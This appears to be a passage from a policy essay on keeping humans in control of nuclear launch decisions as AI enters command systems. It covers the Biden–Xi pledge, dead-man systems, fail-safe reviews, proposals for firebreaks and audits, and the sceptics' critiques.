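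Reputation is a weaker reason to keep the promise, because a secret breach does no damage until somebody exposes it. Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance might be impossible to verify, but they still favour a binding agreement among more nuclear states because a formal promise would make exposure more damaging. They also want each country to write the promise into its own law, and suggest that governments threaten economic sanctions against any state found by intelligence agencies to be building an automated system. The domestic law might matter most, because the engineers and lawyers working on a breach would be the first to learn of it.

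Weak verification is also easier to tolerate here than in a treaty on warhead numbers. A country that secretly builds hundreds of extra warheads may gain a military advantage, and its rival may want to match them. Secretly building a dead-man system makes an accident more likely but does not make the rival's forces easier to destroy, so a government that suspected cheating would have little military reason to cheat in return. It would have good reason to be careful about anything that might set the system off, such as a cyberattack on the other country's communications.

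### From a principle to working safeguards

Several proposals from 2026 would add procedures to the promise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes periodic, comprehensive reviews in which a country looks for weaknesses that could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of its own weapons. Typical safeguards are coded locks on the weapons, physical switches that prevent a detonation, and a rule that no one can launch or detonate a weapon alone. A country can carry out such a review without negotiating with anyone.

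The United States has reviewed its nuclear command system at least twice. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead an independent committee on the system, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Congress required a new review in the 2022 defence act. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, and NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* lists a final report among its downloads. NTI has since held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* records a 2026 joint statement of support, whose signers included the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank.

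Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI makes a new round of fail-safe reviews necessary. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgment was central and that engineers could test the technology adequately. She thinks these assumptions may no longer hold. She adds that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

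A fail-safe review would be a good way to check for dead-man designs. Reviewers could determine what each machine does when contact is lost, and whether any of them can produce a valid launch order without a person. But they would need instructions to look for this, because a leader who arms a dead-man system has authorised the launch in advance, and a review confined to unauthorised use might not examine it. The results would reassure other countries only if the government published some of them.

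The Arms Control Association has focused on rules that several countries could adopt together. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls keeping a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient", because there are no agreed definitions and no one is held accountable for keeping the promise. He wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", barriers inside a command system that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. The summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, similarly calls for agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

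Kimball was more specific in his July speech to the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly. He said that AI used in early warning should stay physically disconnected from launch authority, that AI should not select nuclear targets, and that governments should report to a standing group of experts. Physical disconnection is the most useful of these ideas against a dead-man system, which cannot fire unless something connects its sensors or its timer to the weapons. An auditor could confirm that no such connection exists more easily than that software contains no hidden instruction. But the rule should cover timers and relays as well as AI. Independent audits look feasible if the auditors are citizens with security clearance, but no nuclear state is likely to admit foreign auditors.

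Sceptics think that even a well-kept pledge would change little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, and that the real danger is that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If that is right, Biden and Xi gave up nothing by making their commitment in Lima. An article in War on the Rocks likewise warns against taking "a victory lap", because keeping AI from seizing control of the weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. Four days before the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) judged existing initiatives on military AI inadequate.

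Other critics focus on the person in the loop. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that people who want a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. A tired officer who has seen the software be right many times may not question it as Petrov did.

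The sceptics are right about the assessment of attacks, which the Lima statement doesn't cover, but they are too confident that nobody would automate a launch. People in both the Soviet Union and the United States have proposed doing so, and the Estonia experiment suggests that an aggressor might benefit. A pledge not to automate launches is therefore meaningful, because some officials have wanted to do it.

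Scharre and Depp call China's agreement with the United States "a valuable first step" and add that much work remains. A norm can have some effect without inspectors. Officials who oppose a dead-man project can cite the promise, and if a leader announces such a system, other governments can condemn it as a breach without arguing that it is a bad idea. The norm would restrain a leader much less if he or she built the system in secret, but a secret system would provide no deterrence and would still risk a false alarm.
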